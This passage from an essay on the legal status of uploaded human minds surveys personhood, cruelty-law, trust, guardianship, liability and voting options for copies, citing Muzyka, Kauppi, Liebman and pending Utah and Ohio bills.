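Muzyka (2013), in *The Right to be Uploaded*, considers three possible statuses for what the essay calls an "ent". The ent could be property, perhaps with the respect the law gives human remains. It could have some rights without personhood, which Muzyka likens to the Roman description of a slave as a talking instrument. Or it could be a full person. Muzyka reasons that an artificial arm counts as part of its owner's body, so an artificial brain could too. Later that year Muzyka published a journal article on the subject, *The Outline of Personhood Law Regarding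 Artificial Intelligences and Emulated Human Entities*.

If the source is still alive, Muzyka also considers treating the copy as an adolescent for three to five years, with the source co-signing most of its decisions. If the source died during that time, an appointed representative would take over. Muzyka notes that this arrangement could make the copy of a five-year-old an adult after only five years. It would also give the source power over a copy that is just as competent.

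Muzyka's other option is better for a copy of an adult. The copy would immediately become an equal adult with its own first name and the source's surname, much like a grown child. It would be responsible for its own actions but have no claim to the source's copyrights or the source's seat on a company board. The source could stop the copy from using the source's bank account but would have no power over the copy's life. The copy would still need money of its own, since it would wake up with nothing.

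### Speaking for the source in Finland

A copy's actions could have legal effects even if the copy isn't a legal person. In the master's thesis *The Use of “Uploaded Mind” Personality Constructs for Declarations of Intent*, Kauppi (2021) concludes that under Finnish law an uploaded mind could enter into agreements for its absent source, provided the transaction doesn't require a physical document, a physical signature or witnesses. The copy could perhaps order goods online for its source, but it couldn't make a conventional witnessed will.

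In Kauppi's analysis, the law treats the copy as a tool even though it can think. Unlike a power of attorney, whose content is fixed, a copy can respond to new circumstances and may answer the same question differently on different days. The person copied would therefore have to test whether the copy made the same choices before relying on it.

This arrangement could help a source who was in a coma or out of reach, but it wouldn't help the copy. The copy could commit the source to buying a house but couldn't rent a server for itself. If it objected to a contract, the law would treat the objection only as the source's.

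Letting a copy declare its source's intent could weaken the source's control over copying. An operator might restart the copy until it agreed, on the source's behalf, to further copies. A law that allowed copies to act for their sources should not let them consent to scanning, running or duplicating the source's mind.

### Protection without full personhood

A state could protect a copy without making it a person, as it already does for animals through cruelty laws. Those laws restrict what owners may do, and the authorities can prosecute without the animal having to sue. A similar law could forbid operators from torturing copies, and inspectors could enforce it. Utah's ban on AI personhood probably wouldn't prevent such a law, because it would impose duties on operators without giving copies the rights of a person. One Utah senator who supported the ban was open to giving the Great Salt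 Lake some rights, provided it wasn't called a person.

Ohio's bill would be a much greater obstacle, because a cruelty law would be very hard to apply to something the state had declared unable to feel "for all purposes". That declaration could matter more to a copy in pain than the denial of personhood.

Even a well-enforced cruelty law would leave the copy as property. An owner may sell a healthy dog, make it work or have a vet kill it painlessly, and the dog's wishes have no legal force. The same rules would let an operator sell a contented copy or delete it without pain. Cruelty laws could serve as an emergency minimum while courts and legislators argued about personhood, but they couldn't give a copy the right to refuse sale, work or deletion.

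A trust could give the copy more security. Liebman notes that animals can already benefit from property held in trust. For a copy, the trustee could own the computers and the money set aside to run them. The trust document would need to name someone independent who could take the trustee to court, since the copy couldn't. It should also require the trustee to follow the copy's wishes about where it runs and whom it works for.

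Ohio's bill might also interfere with this, because it would attribute any assets "associated with an AI system" to whoever is responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. An operator could then claim legal ownership of money set aside for the copy. Making the trustee the operator would reduce that risk and give the copy a protector with physical control of the machines.

Guardianship would add someone who could speak for the copy in court. New Zealand has recognised the Whanganui River as a legal person, and Liebman explains that such laws can specify who may speak for nature. But a copy of a competent adult can speak for itself, and a conventional guardian would take decisions away from it, including whether to consent. An advocate would be better if they followed the copy's instructions and decided for it only when it was paused or too badly damaged to answer.

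In Utah, a court couldn't appoint a guardian for a copy without recognising the copy's personhood. A trust or a contract could still pay for an advocate, who could complain to inspectors or sue in the trustee's name. This would be clumsier than letting the copy sue, and it wouldn't work if the person who was copied had never set up the trust.

### Liability and votes

Many people who oppose AI personhood worry that powerful humans would misuse it. A company could put a copy in charge of a dangerous business, register the copy as a person and give it no money. If the business injured someone, the company would blame the copy, which couldn't pay damages. The company could even delete the copy before the trial. The Alliance for Secure AI supported Ohio's bill because the bill would stop companies from avoiding responsibility in this way.

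The danger is real, but states could prevent it without denying personhood. Employers generally have to pay for harm their human employees cause at work, even though those employees are persons. A state could likewise let copies sue and own property while requiring operators to carry insurance and pay for harm done on their behalf. Ohio's bill also lets victims pursue a parent company that deliberately left its AI subsidiary without enough money to pay damages. Legislators could apply that rule to operators without declaring that copies can't feel.

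Duplicates would make it harder to decide who was responsible for harm. According to the Digital Minds Newsletter's *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude’s Constitution*, the legal scholars Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that when an AI agent causes harm, the hardest question will be which AI did it. They propose an "Algorithmic Corporation" to make each agent identifiable and accountable. Copies would need something similar. If one of ten identical copies emptied a bank account, their personalities wouldn't show which one had done it, and the logs might be the only evidence. This is one more reason to keep the logs where the operator can't alter them.

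Suppose a copy steals money on Monday and the operator duplicates it on Tuesday. Both copies remember the theft, but only one existed when it happened. If they share one legal identity, as Rothblatt suggests, both are guilty. If they are separate people, the newer copy is innocent, but it has the same character and also knows where the money is. A court could order both to return what they hold and restrict either one if it was still dangerous, while punishing only the copy that stole the money.

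Giving copies the vote could allow the ballot-stuffing that Sandberg foresaw. Liebman acknowledges a similar worry about AI in general, and also the fear that giving billions of new minds a right to electricity could drain resources. But legal personhood doesn't have to include a vote. Companies and infants are legal persons and can't vote, so a state could let a copy refuse work and go to court without letting it vote.

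Denying copies the vote would be a reasonable place to start, but it would be hard to defend for long. A copy of an adult would understand politics as well as its source did, and would have to live under laws about its own deletion. Rothblatt's shared identity could give all the copies of one person a single vote, which would stop anyone from winning an election by making copies. Sharing a vote would become unfair after the copies had spent twenty years apart, with different jobs and opinions. But if the courts then let them separate, each separation would create a new voter, and a patient operator could make copies to gain votes later unless the law also limited copying.
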